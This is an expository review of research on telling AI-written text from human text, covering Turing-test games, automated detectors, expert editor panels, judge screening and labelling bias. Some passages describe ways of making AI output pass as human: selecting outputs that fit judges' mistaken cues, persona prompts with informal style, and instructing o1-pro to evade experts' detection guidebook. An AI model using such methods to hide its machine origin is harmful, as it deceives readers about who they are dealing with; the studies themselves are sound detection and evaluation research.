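| Repetition | 8% higher | 47% higher |
| Grammatical problems | 5% higher | 15% lower |
| Long words, rare word pairs | Higher | Lower |
| First-person words, family topics | Lower | No clear difference |

Judges relied too little on the clues that worked, and they interpreted grammar backwards. Some participants said bad grammar suggested a poor AI, while others said it suggested a fallible human. *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026) lists fluency as another cue that can support either verdict.

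Jakesch and colleagues asked a separate group of workers whether the texts were nonsensical or repetitive, without asking who had written them. They then applied a rule that labeled a text as AI if at least one in three of these workers had marked either fault. The rule was right 58.8% of the time, compared with 51.7% for judges who had to say directly who wrote the text. Misreading cues therefore lowered the judges' accuracy by at least seven percentage points. But 58.8% is still low, so the texts seem to have contained few clues that were obvious to people.

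Zhao and colleagues' 92.5% is higher than Jakesch and colleagues' 58.8% partly because comparing two texts is easier than judging one. But on the bell-curve model, 58.8% on single texts corresponds to only about 62% on pairs, so the format explains little of the gap. The methods may explain some of the rest, since Jakesch and colleagues' rule used only two faults and Zhao and colleagues' classifier used 12 features.

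Shared mistakes make judges predictable and therefore easy to exploit. Jakesch and colleagues trained classifiers to predict which texts people would take for human, then used them to select AI-written self-descriptions. In three further experiments, judges labeled 65.7% of the selected texts as human, but only 51.7% of the texts people had written, which gives a d′ of about −0.36. The researchers achieved this by choosing the outputs that best fitted the judges' mistaken beliefs, without improving the model.

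### What newer models change

Nonsense and repetition were useful clues for earlier models, length for GPT-4, and punctuation for GPT-5, so a rule that judges learn from one model may be useless for the next. How well a rule works also depends on the subject. *Discerning Authorship in Online Health Communities* (Shulman, Kitkowska and Warner, 2026) found that people showed little ability to distinguish AI-written from human-written health advice, and that their rules of thumb tended to be worse for advice about diabetes than for advice about back pain.

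Text from newer models still contains clues, at least in longer documents. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave recent models texts averaging 751 words and no examples for comparison. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon detected 97% of the fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human ones. Pangram, a commercial detector, also caught 97% and flagged no human texts. The models did worse when an AI had rewritten or polished a person's text. In a smaller sample of such texts, Carbon labeled the prose correctly 79% of the time, although some of the edits had changed only a few words.

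People may not be able to use these clues, since software can combine hundreds of faint regularities that no reader would notice. Zhao and colleagues' result is stronger evidence that human judges failed, because the classifier used features that the judges themselves had mentioned. Even so, a reader who sees that one text has more commas than another may not know how much weight to give the difference.

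### Asking questions and reading transcripts

Live judges have an advantage over readers of a transcript because they can follow up a suspicious answer. To measure this advantage, researchers give transcripts of live tests to people who took no part in them. In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024) gave 500 transcripts to 109 students, who were right 48.6% of the time, compared with 64.8% for the original live judges. However, the live judges came from social media and the students from a university, so differences between the two groups could explain the gap.

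*Judging the Judges* (Rathi, Bergen and Jones, 2025) repeated the comparison with both groups drawn from the same student population. The live judges were right in 64% of 616 games, and the 50 students who read the transcripts were right in 60% of their judgments. This difference is not statistically significant, though the live judges may still have had an advantage of several points. The earlier gap of 16 points probably came mostly from drawing the two groups from different populations.

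Readers and live judges gave the same verdict on a conversation 68% of the time. Both groups could spot ELIZA, but readers judged GPT-4o to be human 84% of the time when it was prompted to write informally and make spelling mistakes, compared with 73% for real humans. A model that convinces the person it is talking to can therefore also convince people who only read the conversation.

Researchers can also use transcripts to test software on the conversations that fooled people. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) took 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's three-party games. The table compares the live judges with two language models that read the transcripts.

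| Judge | All pairs | Machine without persona | Machine with persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 96% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 93% | 58% |
| People, live | 55% | 69% | 40% |

GPTZero, a commercial detector that looks for statistical patterns in wording, scored 89%, better than all of them. The persona hardly affected its score, so the conversations still contained signs of a machine even when judges preferred the machine to a human. GPTZero identified ELIZA in only 59% of pairs, while both language models identified it every time. GPTZero seems to detect patterns typical of language models rather than of machines in general.

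Hager and colleagues point out that the best software judges were newer than the models in the transcripts and may have learned from those models' outputs. A detector might do worse on a model released after it. But this affects only how far the result generalizes, because even a detector trained on GPT-4.5's outputs would have to rely on clues present in the transcripts.

### Questions and reasons in live games

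The clues live judges get depend on what they ask. Jones and Bergen sorted the questions in 783 two-party games for *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023). Small talk was the most common approach (27%), followed by tests of knowledge and reasoning (23%) and questions about the immediate situation, such as the time (17%). Judges were most often right in games where they switched to another language or tested the partner's humor or human experience. They were least often right when they asked about opinions, daily activities or the weather.

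These figures don't show that the questions caused the judges' success. Judges who accused their partner of being a machine also did well, but Jones and Bergen think judges usually make that accusation because they are already suspicious. Judges who have noticed something odd may also be more willing to try an unusual question. To find out which questions work, researchers would have to assign questions to judges at random.

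A successful question can also stop working once prompt writers know about it. The prompt in the later three-party games specified that the persona spoke only American English, so refusing to answer in another language would fit the character.

In the Finnish test, Segersven and Henttonen had judges give a provisional verdict and a reason after every question, which produced 178 verdicts. The researchers sorted the reasons into types and scored each type by subtracting wrong verdicts from right ones and dividing by all verdicts, including undecided ones.

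| Main reason for the verdict | Verdicts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Known strengths and limits of language models | 24 | 0.29 |
| Memories, feelings, tastes and other signs of a self | 73 | 0.14 |
| Physical presence and situation | 14 | 0.00 |
| Consistency with earlier answers | 9 | −0.11 |
| Language, such as slang or grammar | 58 | −0.35 |

Half the judges began with language, which was the least accurate basis for a verdict. Sixteen people cited colloquial Finnish as a clue in 23 verdicts, always as a sign of a human. They were right twice, wrong 15 times and undecided six times. In earlier games of this kind, where the impostor was a person from outside the group, language was the most accurate clue. An outsider often gets the local idiom slightly wrong, but a language model told to write casually can reproduce it well.

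The positive scores are less certain. The score for knowledge of language models narrowly misses statistical significance, and the two researchers at first disagreed about how to classify 39% of the verdicts. Judges' confidence was a poor guide to which reasons led to correct verdicts. Those who had relied at least once on signs of a self were less confident at the end, although those signs had led to more right verdicts than wrong ones.

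American students had similar ideas about what a human sounds like. In the 2025 comparison by Rathi and colleagues, they often cited an informal tone or a plausible backstory when they judged a partner to be human, and unnatural replies or a lack of personality when they judged it to be an AI. One judge was completely certain that GPT-4o was human because it used abbreviations such as "hbu" and "prob". Another was just as certain that a real person was an AI, partly because that person had brought chips and guacamole to a Thanksgiving party for friends.

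### From "judges cannot tell" to "the outputs are equivalent"

There is a limit to how well any judge could do, and it depends only on how different the two kinds of text are. Suppose that half the texts come from people and half from a machine. Let p be the probability that a person writes a particular text and q the probability that the machine writes it. The best possible judge always names the likelier source. Adding up over all possible texts gives

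best accuracy = ½ Σ max(p, q) = ½ + D/2, where D = ½ Σ |p − q|

D is 0 if people and the machine produce every text equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same text. No judge can be more accurate than the best possible judge, so if a judge's true accuracy is a, D is at least 2a − 1. An accuracy of 50% therefore shows only that D is at least 0, which is always true. GPTZero sorted single conversations from the three-party games with 77% accuracy, so D is about 0.55 or more for the same mixture of conversations.

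If human judges can't tell machine text from human text, that alone is weak evidence that the two are equivalent. The evidence is stronger if the judges can detect small differences in other texts, if trained classifiers and strong language models also fail on the same material, and if there are enough verdicts to rule out a difference that matters. Even then, the conclusion covers only the texts tested. A machine that matches people in five minutes of small talk may be easy to identify in a longer exchange. None of the experiments described here supports full equivalence, and wherever researchers tested good software on the same texts, it found differences that most people had missed.

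A claim about human readers needs less support. If a company wants to know whether customers will notice that a machine writes its replies, the right judges are people like those customers, reading the replies as customers do. If the sample is large enough and they can't tell, GPTZero's ability to detect the text doesn't affect the conclusion.

Neither result shows which text is better. Zhao and colleagues used only answers that had earned full marks, so the human and machine answers were equally correct by that standard, even though a classifier could tell them apart. Conversely, a machine's medical advice can read exactly like a doctor's but recommend the wrong dose.

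## Choosing judges: what kind of expertise helps

Researchers call judges experts for different reasons. Some have read a great deal of model-written text, some know the subject of the answers, and some have practised judging. A judge can have one of these skills without the others. For example, a cardiologist who has never used a chatbot can catch a wrong dose but may not recognize ChatGPT's prose.

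### Experience with model-written text

The best evidence that some people can reliably spot machine text comes from *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025). The researchers paired 150 nonfiction articles from eight American publications, including the *New York Times* and *Smithsonian Magazine*, with articles that language models wrote from the same titles and subtitles. Judges read the 300 articles in five batches of 60, each half human and half AI. The average length in each batch was between about 600 and 800 words. Judges labeled each article and explained the label in a paragraph, but never learned which labels were right.

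Five freelancers read the first batch, in which GPT-4o had written the AI articles. Four did little better than chance. On average, they labeled 57% of the AI articles and 52% of the human ones as AI, and rated their confidence at 4 out of 5. None of the four used language models for writing. The fifth, who edited AI-generated text every day, labeled 58 of the 60 articles correctly.

To find more people like the fifth judge, an editor, the researchers recruited ten freelancers who edited or wrote for a living, often used language models and had edited the models' output. Each recruit first labeled five articles that most of the original judges had got wrong. Five recruits got at least four right and went on to the rest of the batch, where the pass mark was 54 out of 60. Four passed and joined the fifth judge on the expert panel for the other four batches.

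Six of the ten recruits didn't make the panel despite having the right background. Some of them may have been good judges, since the articles in the first test were unusually hard, but frequent use of ChatGPT for writing doesn't guarantee the skill. The contrast with non-users is also less certain than the scores suggest. Five of the 15 people tested met the standard, and if experience made no difference, there would still be about a 15% chance that all four of the original low scorers were among the ten who didn't.

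The people who passed were very good. The table shows the percentage of AI articles each judge caught in each batch. The last column shows the percentage of all human articles the judge wrongly labeled as AI.

| | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o, paraphrased | o1-pro | o1-pro, "humanized" | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 97 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 90 | 7 |
| Judge 2 | 97 | 80 | 87 | 90 | 87 | 12 |
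| Judge 3 | 87 | 100 | 93 | 17 | 0 | 2 |
| Judge 4 | 90 | 97 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 6 |
| Judge 5 | 93 | 93 | 93 | 93 | 93 | 1 |
| Majority of five | 100 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 100 | 0 |

The panel's majority vote was wrong on one of the 300 articles. Scores from the first batch slightly overstate the judges' accuracy, because the researchers used that batch to select them, but the panel was right about 239 of the 240 articles in the later batches.

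Two of those batches contained disguised text. In one, GPT-4o had paraphrased its articles sentence by sentence, which made almost no difference to detection. For the other, the researchers asked each expert to list the clues they looked for, combined the lists into a guidebook, and instructed o1-pro to write articles that would get past a reader using the guidebook. Four of the five experts still caught at least 87% of these articles. Judge 3, who took contractions and slang as signs of a human author, caught none. The panel still had a perfect score on that batch, but the average judge's detection rate fell to 74%, from 93% on the first batch.

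The experts' advantage came largely from knowing the models' specific habits. Non-experts suspected any fancy word, while experts knew which ones the models overused, such as "testament" and "crucial". One expert noticed recurring names, and 63% of the GPT-4o articles included an Emily or a Sarah. Non-experts also expected people to write more grammatically than machines, the same backwards assumption that Jakesch and colleagues found.

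Knowledge of this kind goes out of date. Judge 2, who relied heavily on vocabulary and had never used Claude, flagged 30% of the human articles in the Claude batch. The other three experts who were new to Claude didn't have this problem, so the skill can carry over to an unfamiliar model. But all the models in this study are now old, and a panel chosen in 2024 may not do as well with current ones.

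### Why other studies find little effect of experience

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen asked the judges in their three-party games how much they knew about language models and how often they used chatbots. Neither answer consistently predicted accuracy across the students and the Prolific workers. Even judges who did research on language models had no clear advantage. Zhao and colleagues found that frequent chatbot users were no better at recognizing GPT-4's answers. With GPT-5's answers, they did better and gave more weight to the informative features, but only when the task was to find the AI's answer. Perhaps using a chatbot teaches people what AI text looks like but not much about human text.

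The amount of text partly explains the conflict. Jones and Bergen's persona prompt instructed the model to keep most replies under five words, leave out apostrophes and never end a sentence with a period. In a typical game with about four exchanges, a judge might see 20 words from the machine, too few to reveal overused words such as "testament". One of Russell and colleagues' articles had 600 or more. The persona also removed formal prose, which frequent users know best. Changing the style alone probably wouldn't have been enough, since most of the experts still identified the humanized articles as machine-written, but those articles were long enough for other habits to show.

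How a study measures experience matters too. Jones and Bergen, like Zhao and colleagues, used a survey question about chatbot use, which puts someone who asks for recipes every day in the same category as a professional editor. Russell and colleagues selected people by what they used the models for, and then by a test. One of their four low scorers, who worked in finance and operations, used ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama daily.

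A survey question about chatbot use could easily miss a skill that only a few frequent users have. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one in five daily users of chatbots uses them for writing, that 40% of those people detect AI text with 95% accuracy, and that everyone else has 55% accuracy. Daily users would average 58%, only three points more than people who never use a chatbot.

Listeners more familiar with AI were more accurate in a test of spoken conversation. In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) had 397 people listen to short recorded dialogues in an online game and say whether one of the speakers was a human or a machine. Across 2,968 judgments, listeners who called themselves most familiar with AI were right 78.8% of the time, compared with 64.2% for the least familiar. The human-machine dialogues lasted only 20 to 60 seconds, but a voice offers more clues than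 a few typed words. The nine systems spoke with overly regular rhythm and intonation, and they agreed and apologized too much. Listeners judged no system to be human more than 31% of the time.

It is unclear how much of the nearly 15-point gap reflects skill. About two thirds of the dialogues in the test set had a synthetic voice, so a listener who always answered "machine" would have been right about 67% of the time, more often than the least familiar group. People who know AI well may simply be more inclined to suspect it. Younger listeners also did better than older ones, and since Li and colleagues compare each characteristic separately, age could explain part of the gap.

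In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025) tested 19 experts, all native speakers who worked on or with language models. The experts judged about 8,800 examples across nine languages, usually pairs with one human text and one machine text. They distinguished human from machine text with an average accuracy of 87.6%, but their accuracy varied very widely with the material.

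| Material | Format | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Russian news | Pairs | 100% |
| Chinese questions and answers (GPT-4o) | Pairs | 99.6% |
| Hindi news | Pairs | 85.2% |
| Russian academic summaries | Single texts | 80.0% |
| Kazakh Wikipedia | Pairs | 79.7% |
| Vietnamese Wikipedia | Pairs | 50.7% |
| Arabic dialect tweets | Single texts | 50.1% |

Length could explain the results for tweets but not for the Wikipedia passages. Wang and colleagues suggest that models imitate Wikipedia well because it is so common in their training data. Many of the figures come from a single judge, so one person's weakness could be mistaken for a property of the language. The study also had no lay judges, so it shows that people with this background can often detect machine text, but not how much the background helped.

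### Knowledge of the subject or the craft

Concern about using crowd workers to judge quality is older than ChatGPT. *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer, 2021) compared English teachers with workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Both groups rated stories written by people and by a language model. The teachers rated the human stories higher. The workers rated both kinds similarly, even after strict screening of their work history, unless they saw a human story and a machine story side by side. Russell and colleagues note that some of those workers spent only a few seconds on long texts. Lack of effort was therefore part of the problem, along with lack of knowledge.

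In the same year, Freitag and colleagues published *Experts, Errors, and Context*, a large study of machine translation. Professional translators read whole documents and marked every error by type and severity. Their ranking of the systems differed substantially from the crowd workers' ranking, and they clearly preferred human translations to machine ones. The translators knew both languages and shared a procedure that a judge without the second language could not have followed.

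Expert and ordinary readers can also want different things from a text. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, recruited 28 writers from leading American master's programs in creative writing. The writers and three AI models each imitated well-known authors in passages of up to 450 words. The same writers and 516 college-educated readers from Prolific then compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which. In a second round, the AI passages came from versions of GPT-4o that were each given extra training on one author's complete works.

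The table gives all results as AI win rates because the published odds ratios can make preferences look stronger than they are. For writing quality in the first round, the writers' odds ratio was 0.13, which Chakrabarty and colleagues describe as roughly an eightfold preference for human prose. This ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one. These odds are inverses, so the ratio is the square of the ordinary odds of choosing the AI passage. The ordinary odds are therefore √0.13 = 0.36, and the AI's win rate is 0.36/1.36, or about 27%.

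| | Quality: trained writers | Quality: general readers | Style: trained writers | Style: general readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI with instructions and sample passages | 27% | 57% | 29% | 51% |
| AI with extra training on the author | 58% | 70% | 74% | 80% |

In the first round, the writers preferred the quality of the human passages and the general readers preferred that of the AI's, so the result depended on the choice of judges. After the extra training, both groups preferred the AI's passages, the general readers by a wider margin.

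The writers also agreed with one another far more than the general readers did. In the first round, their kappa for quality was 0.41, against 0.08 for the general readers. We'd expect this if the writers had learned a common standard, but it doesn't prove that the standard is right for everyone, since people who read for pleasure may reasonably like different things. With a kappa of 0.08, one general reader's verdict is almost no help in predicting another's, though the average of hundreds can still show what the group prefers.

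Recognizing AI prose may also have affected the writers' judgments of quality. In the first round, they were less likely to choose a passage if the detector Pangram gave it a high AI score, while general readers showed little of this tendency. Clichés explained part of the writers' tendency, but writers might mark down a cliché because it is bad writing or because it suggests a machine, and their choices don't show which. The 28 writers were also judging their peers' work, though never their own passages, and may have shared those peers' tastes.

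When answers are factual, how closely a judge's expertise matches the subject can matter more than whether the judge is called an expert. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, a 2026 study of long answers to research questions, compared judges whose expertise was near the topic with judges whose expertise matched it closely. When their assessments differed from a model's, both groups kept their own answer around 15 to 17% of the time. The near-experts were more likely to defer to the model, while the closely matched experts tended to treat the difference as a matter of opinion. Judges who know enough to follow an answer, but not enough to dispute it, may be especially easy to persuade.

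In that study, automatic judges (language models that score other models' answers) agreed more with the near-experts. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports that Bavaresco and colleagues tested 11 models on 20 tasks and similarly found that the models' labels were closer to those of non-experts than to those of experts. If a developer checks an automatic judge against crowd workers and the two agree well, both may be missing the same errors.

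*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) is a study of people and models sorting texts into categories. Its crowd workers agreed with the other human coders less than those coders agreed with each other, despite bot checks and a block on copying and pasting.

Published evaluations also use "expert" loosely. *RAVEL* (2026), an evaluation of AI writing, used 36 "experts in writing" who had at least a bachelor's degree. Most had studied subjects such as literature, history or psychology, but seven came from fields such as engineering or computer science. Their kappa was 0.71, higher than the kappa for Chakrabarty and colleagues' writers, but the two groups did different tasks, so the figures don't show which group knew more about writing. A reader needs to know what the experts had done or what test they had passed.

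### Turing's case for average judges

Turing wanted ordinary people as judges. His 1950 paper refers to an average interrogator. In *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (1952), a BBC radio discussion, he replaced the single interrogator with a jury and said its members should not be experts on machines.

*In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) reconstructs two reasons for Turing to prefer judges who are not experts on machines. First, experts may not see a machine as intelligent if they understand how it works. Turing wrote in 1948 that whether we see intelligence in something depends partly on our own state of mind and training. One man might consider a machine intelligent and another might not, because the second "would have found out the rules of its behaviour". Second, Turing was interested in when educated people in general would speak of thinking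 machines without expecting an argument, and specialists might be too close to the machines to notice that change.

The first reason is a good one if judges are deciding whether a machine thinks. A programmer who knows how a chess program searches for moves may refuse to call it intelligent however well it plays. The reason is much weaker if judges are deciding whether a machine wrote a text. An editor who recognizes the words a model overuses has also found out the rules of its behavior, but this leads to the right answer. Ordinary judges are biased too. Gonçalves points out that Turing knew people easily feel they are competing against something alive.

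Experts are worth using because only good judges can find out whether the text contains clues. By the bound from the previous section, the non-experts' accuracy of about 52% on Russell and colleagues' first batch implies only that D is at least about 0.05. The panel's 239 correct verdicts out of 240 imply that D is at least about 0.99 for the later batches. Jones and Bergen suggest recruiting experts in AI or psychology to see whether anyone can reliably identify the models that fooled their participants.

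Each kind of judge answers a different question, so the claim that an evaluation has to support should decide who takes part.

| Question | Suitable judges |
|---|---|
| Will the public notice that a machine wrote this? | A sample of that public, not selected for skill |
| Can anyone tell from the text? | Frequent users of language models who have passed a detection test |
| Will readers enjoy it? | People who read that kind of writing |
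| Is it well written or well translated? | Trained writers or translators |
| Is it correct? | People who know that exact subject |

### Screening judges on known answers

Many researchers screen judges by their record on other jobs. *Leaving, Staying, or Living There?* (2026), a study of common sense about how long events last, accepted crowd workers with approval rates above 95% and required them to spend at least five seconds on each task. Chakrabarty and colleagues' general readers had approval rates of 100% and still hardly agreed with one another. An approval rate shows that previous employers accepted someone's work, but that work may have been unrelated to judging text, such as tagging photographs.

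Another method is to keep the judges who agree most with the rest. *Leaving, Staying, or Living There?* did this after collecting the answers, and *RAVEL* chose the five experts with the highest agreement to recheck all the scores. Such filtering removes careless judges, but it also removes anyone who is right when the majority is wrong. For example, if most judges think good grammar indicates a human author, a judge who knows that it doesn't will look unreliable.

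A test with known answers avoids this problem. When the task is to tell human text from machine text, the organizers know the answers because they know where each text came from. Half the items should be human and half machine, so that a judge who always gives the same verdict scores only 50%. The pass mark depends on how many weak judges the organizers can tolerate and how many good ones they are willing to reject. The table gives the chance of passing each of three tests, assuming all items are equally hard.

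| Judge's true accuracy | At least 4 of 5 | At least 16 of 20 | At least 54 of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 19% | 0.6% | Practically 0% |
| 70% | 53% | 24% | Less than 0.1% |
| 90% | 92% | 96% | 61% |

A five-item test is too short to use alone. If 40 of 100 applicants are 90% accurate and the other 60 are guessing, about 37 good judges and 11 guessers will pass. With 20 items and a pass mark of 16, about 38 good judges and probably no guessers will pass. The 60-item test excludes nearly everyone whose true accuracy is below 80%, but it also rejects 39% of judges whose true accuracy is exactly 90%. Giving a short test before a long one, as Russell and colleagues did, saves money because only the people who pass the first take the second.

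Preference ratings rarely have a right answer, so the organizers have to create one to test a judge. They can take a good answer, add an error to a copy of it, for example by changing a dose, reversing a conclusion or deleting a necessary step, and then check whether the judge prefers the original. The errors should resemble those that matter in the real evaluation, because a judge who notices scrambled paragraphs may still miss a false citation.

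Practice before the test may help. Wang and colleagues say that judges who first saw some labeled examples became more confident and more accurate. The evidence is thin, because they mostly gave examples for some datasets and not for others. Judges labeled one set of Chinese answers both with and without examples, but their accuracy was already 99.6% without them, so examples could barely improve it. In Jakesch and colleagues' experiments, where the texts contained few obvious clues, immediate feedback didn't help. Organizers who provide practice items need different ones for the test.

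A judge who passes an entrance test can still fail on later material. Judge 3 scored 90% on the batch that served as the entrance test, then missed all 30 of the humanized articles. Organizers can catch this by mixing a few known items from each new system into the evaluation. They should also report how many applicants failed, because readers would interpret "five experts detected the text" differently if they knew the researchers had to test 15 people to find them.

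Screening for skill also changes whom the judges represent. If organizers remove everyone who can't spot AI text, the remaining judges can't show whether the public would notice it. To find that out, organizers should screen with items whose answers are known and that any attentive reader would get right, such as a conversation with ELIZA or an answer about the wrong topic. These items probably remove only judges who weren't reading, and keep those who may be as easy to fool as the public.

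## What judges believe beforehand and what they are told

Judges bring their own beliefs to a test. They may have heard that a certain model is the best available, assume that most strangers online are bots, or hold firm views on the question being answered. Organizers add to these beliefs through their instructions. Such beliefs are one reason equally skilled judges give different verdicts.

### One model, three descriptions

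*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) tested how a model's description affects people's opinion of it after they use it. Each of 162 American Prolific workers used one of six models, three from OpenAI's GPT family and three from Anthropic's Claude family. Each family had a weak, a middling and a strong model by the public rankings of the time (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-5, for example). Before starting, participants read a page with a model's name, its release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. A third read about the model they would actually use, another third about a stronger model from the same family, and the rest about a weaker one.

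Everyone then did three tasks with the model. They tried to reproduce a target image, wrote a message applying for a sales job, and made up funny phrases for sets of letters such as YOLD ("Your Orientation Lacks Direction"). They rated the model before the first task and again after the last.

| Description of the model | Usefulness and ease of use, before (1–5) | Intelligence, before (1–7) | Change after use |
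|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated | 4.21 | 5.46 | Down |
| Accurate | 4.05 | 5.33 | Slightly down |
| Understated | 3.96 | 4.79 | Up |

The page alone made a difference of 0.67 points in the intelligence rating, about two thirds of a standard deviation. Using the model only partly closed this gap. How much remained is unclear, because Morabito and colleagues report no significance test for the ratings after use. They show that the more a page had understated the model, the more its rating rose, but the same pattern would appear if the effect of the page were wearing off completely.

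The quality of the work depended on the real model's tier. GPT-5 scored the finished products from 1 to 5, and each step up in the real tier raised the score by 0.44 standard deviations (p = 0.0006). Each step up in the described tier raised it by 0.14, which isn't significant (p = 0.28). The p-value implies a 95% range of roughly −0.11 to 0.38, so the description may still have had some effect.

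Morabito and colleagues then looked for predictors of the change in each person's ratings. In the table, a coefficient of 0.5 means a rise of one standard deviation in the predictor went with a rise of half a standard deviation in the rating.

| Predictor | Usefulness and ease of use | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the finished work | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| Whether the model met expectations | 0.47 | 0.50 |
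| Growth in confidence at doing the tasks with it | 0.47 | 0.36 |

Only the last two predictors are significant. The paper's title claims more than these results support. Each participant gave the ratings, the confidence and the judgment about expectations in one session, so enjoying the session could raise all three. GPT-5's quality scores were also noisy. They had a correlation of only 0.30 with the average human rating, and human raters agreed with one another no better. Scores that noisy would predict little even if participants did respond to quality.

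The description also changed how people worked. On the letters task, people who expected a strong model sent more messages and wrote shorter ones, and the phrases they submitted were about twice as close to the model's wording. So in an interactive test, judges' expectations can change the conversation that the judges evaluate.

### Whether leaderboards have the same problem

The experiment by Morabito and colleagues doesn't establish their conclusion that the preference data behind public leaderboards measure people's expectations at least as much as they measure the models. Each participant rated a single model whose name was shown, whereas Arena counts only votes on unnamed models towards its ranking. Arena also discards votes in which a model reveals its identity, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). A visitor who expects a lot from AI in general expects it from both models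 being compared, so that expectation cancels out.

A model's reputation can still affect a vote if the visitor recognizes its style. Software can recognize models this way very accurately. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier that matched answers to five chatbots with 97.1% accuracy, where guessing would give 20%. With a set of four open models, it was still right 91% of the time when the models had to write plain text without lists or bold type. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5, without special training, named the right laboratory for 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, but for at most 35% of texts from eight other laboratories. The AI readers usually mistook one Chinese model, Kimi K3, for Claude, so a model might benefit from another's reputation.

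Neither study tested people, and the share of visitors who recognize the models they vote on is unknown. But even a small share could affect the rankings. In a hypothetical case where 10% of voters recognize a favorite and this raises its chance of winning their votes from 50% to 65%, its overall win rate rises to 51.5%. That is a gain of about 10 Elo points, or two thirds of the gap between Arena's first and tenth models in September 2026.

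Arena could estimate the effect of names from data it already has. In its side-by-side mode, visitors choose two named models and vote on them, though these votes don't count. If a model won more often against the same rival with its name showing than with it hidden, the difference would suggest how much its reputation affects votes. The comparison would need care, because people who choose a pair of models may differ from those who get a random pair.

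### The same text with a different label

Telling judges that a machine wrote a text often lowers their opinion of it. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) used passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that retells one trivial incident in 99 styles. GPT-4 wrote versions of 30 of them. 556 people read pairs of passages, one by Queneau in English translation and one by GPT-4, and chose the better example of each style. One group saw no author labels, one saw correct labels and one saw swapped labels.

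| Labels | GPT-4's passage chosen |
|---|---|
| None | 55.3% |
| Correct | 47.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% |

Readers preferred GPT-4's passages when they saw no labels, but had no statistically significant preference when the labels were correct. The 13.7-point difference between correct and swapped labels may partly reflect deference to a famous author rather than a general preference for humans over machines, because the labels named Queneau and his translator. Haverals and Martin repeated the experiment with neutral labels, but only with language models as judges. The models' bias towards the passage labelled as human was stronger than the readers', at 34.3 points in the main experiment.

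A label can also weaken a judge's ability to tell good from bad. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 people to rate the logic of online comments from 1 to 5. Half the comments contained a fallacy, such as arguing that a practice must be right because it is traditional. Each participant saw either the same source label on every comment or no label at all.

| Label | Average rating of fallacious comments |
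|---|---|
| None | 2.40 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| Human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |

Sound comments averaged 3.84, with little difference between labels. They therefore outscored fallacious comments by about 1.4 points without a label but only 0.5 with the "human" label. Adding a constant to each group's scores couldn't correct this, because the label changed only the ratings of fallacious comments. People who saw either of the two labels that put the human first also finished about three minutes sooner, so they may have read less critically.

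The largest body of evidence is on creative writing. Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds* summarizes 16 experiments that Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans ran with 27,000 participants. Telling readers that AI was involved in the writing lowered their evaluations by 6.2% on average, and nothing the researchers tried reliably reduced the penalty. They collected the data between March 2023 and June 2024, and attitudes may have changed since.

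*Know Your Author* (2026) found no reliable effect of authorship labels on ratings of short fiction. Stories averaged 4.72 with a human label, 4.52 with an AI label and 4.37 with no label. But with 254 readers split into three groups, the difference between the two labels is uncertain, with a 95% range of about −0.2 to 0.6 points. A 6.2% penalty would be about 0.3 points here, which is within that range, so the two findings are compatible.

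The effect also depends on what people are judging. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that an AI label made a news article seem less accurate. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found that policy arguments persuade people equally well with or without a label. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages*, reports that most of the more than 1,500 participants believed the labels, so disbelief doesn't explain the result. An organizer therefore can't use the penalty measured on one kind of text to correct the scores of another.

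### What blinding removes

Blinding means hiding the source of each text from the judges. It removes the direct effect of labels, names and reputations, but judges can still guess the source. It also doesn't remove preferences for a style, since a judge who likes bullet points can favor them without knowing which model wrote the text.

Researchers sometimes check the blinding by asking judges afterwards who they think wrote each text. If judges give higher ratings to the texts they credit to humans, their guesses may have biased the ratings, but they may also have guessed that a text was human because they liked it. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) found that people who looked at unlabeled pictures tended to credit the ones they liked to humans, whatever the real source.

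Comparing the guesses with the actual sources is a better check. If judges can't identify the source more often than chance, their guesses can't have systematically favored one system, but if they can, the guesses may have affected the ratings. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), therapists and users distinguished therapists' answers from models' answers well above chance, but their ability to do so didn't significantly predict their ratings.

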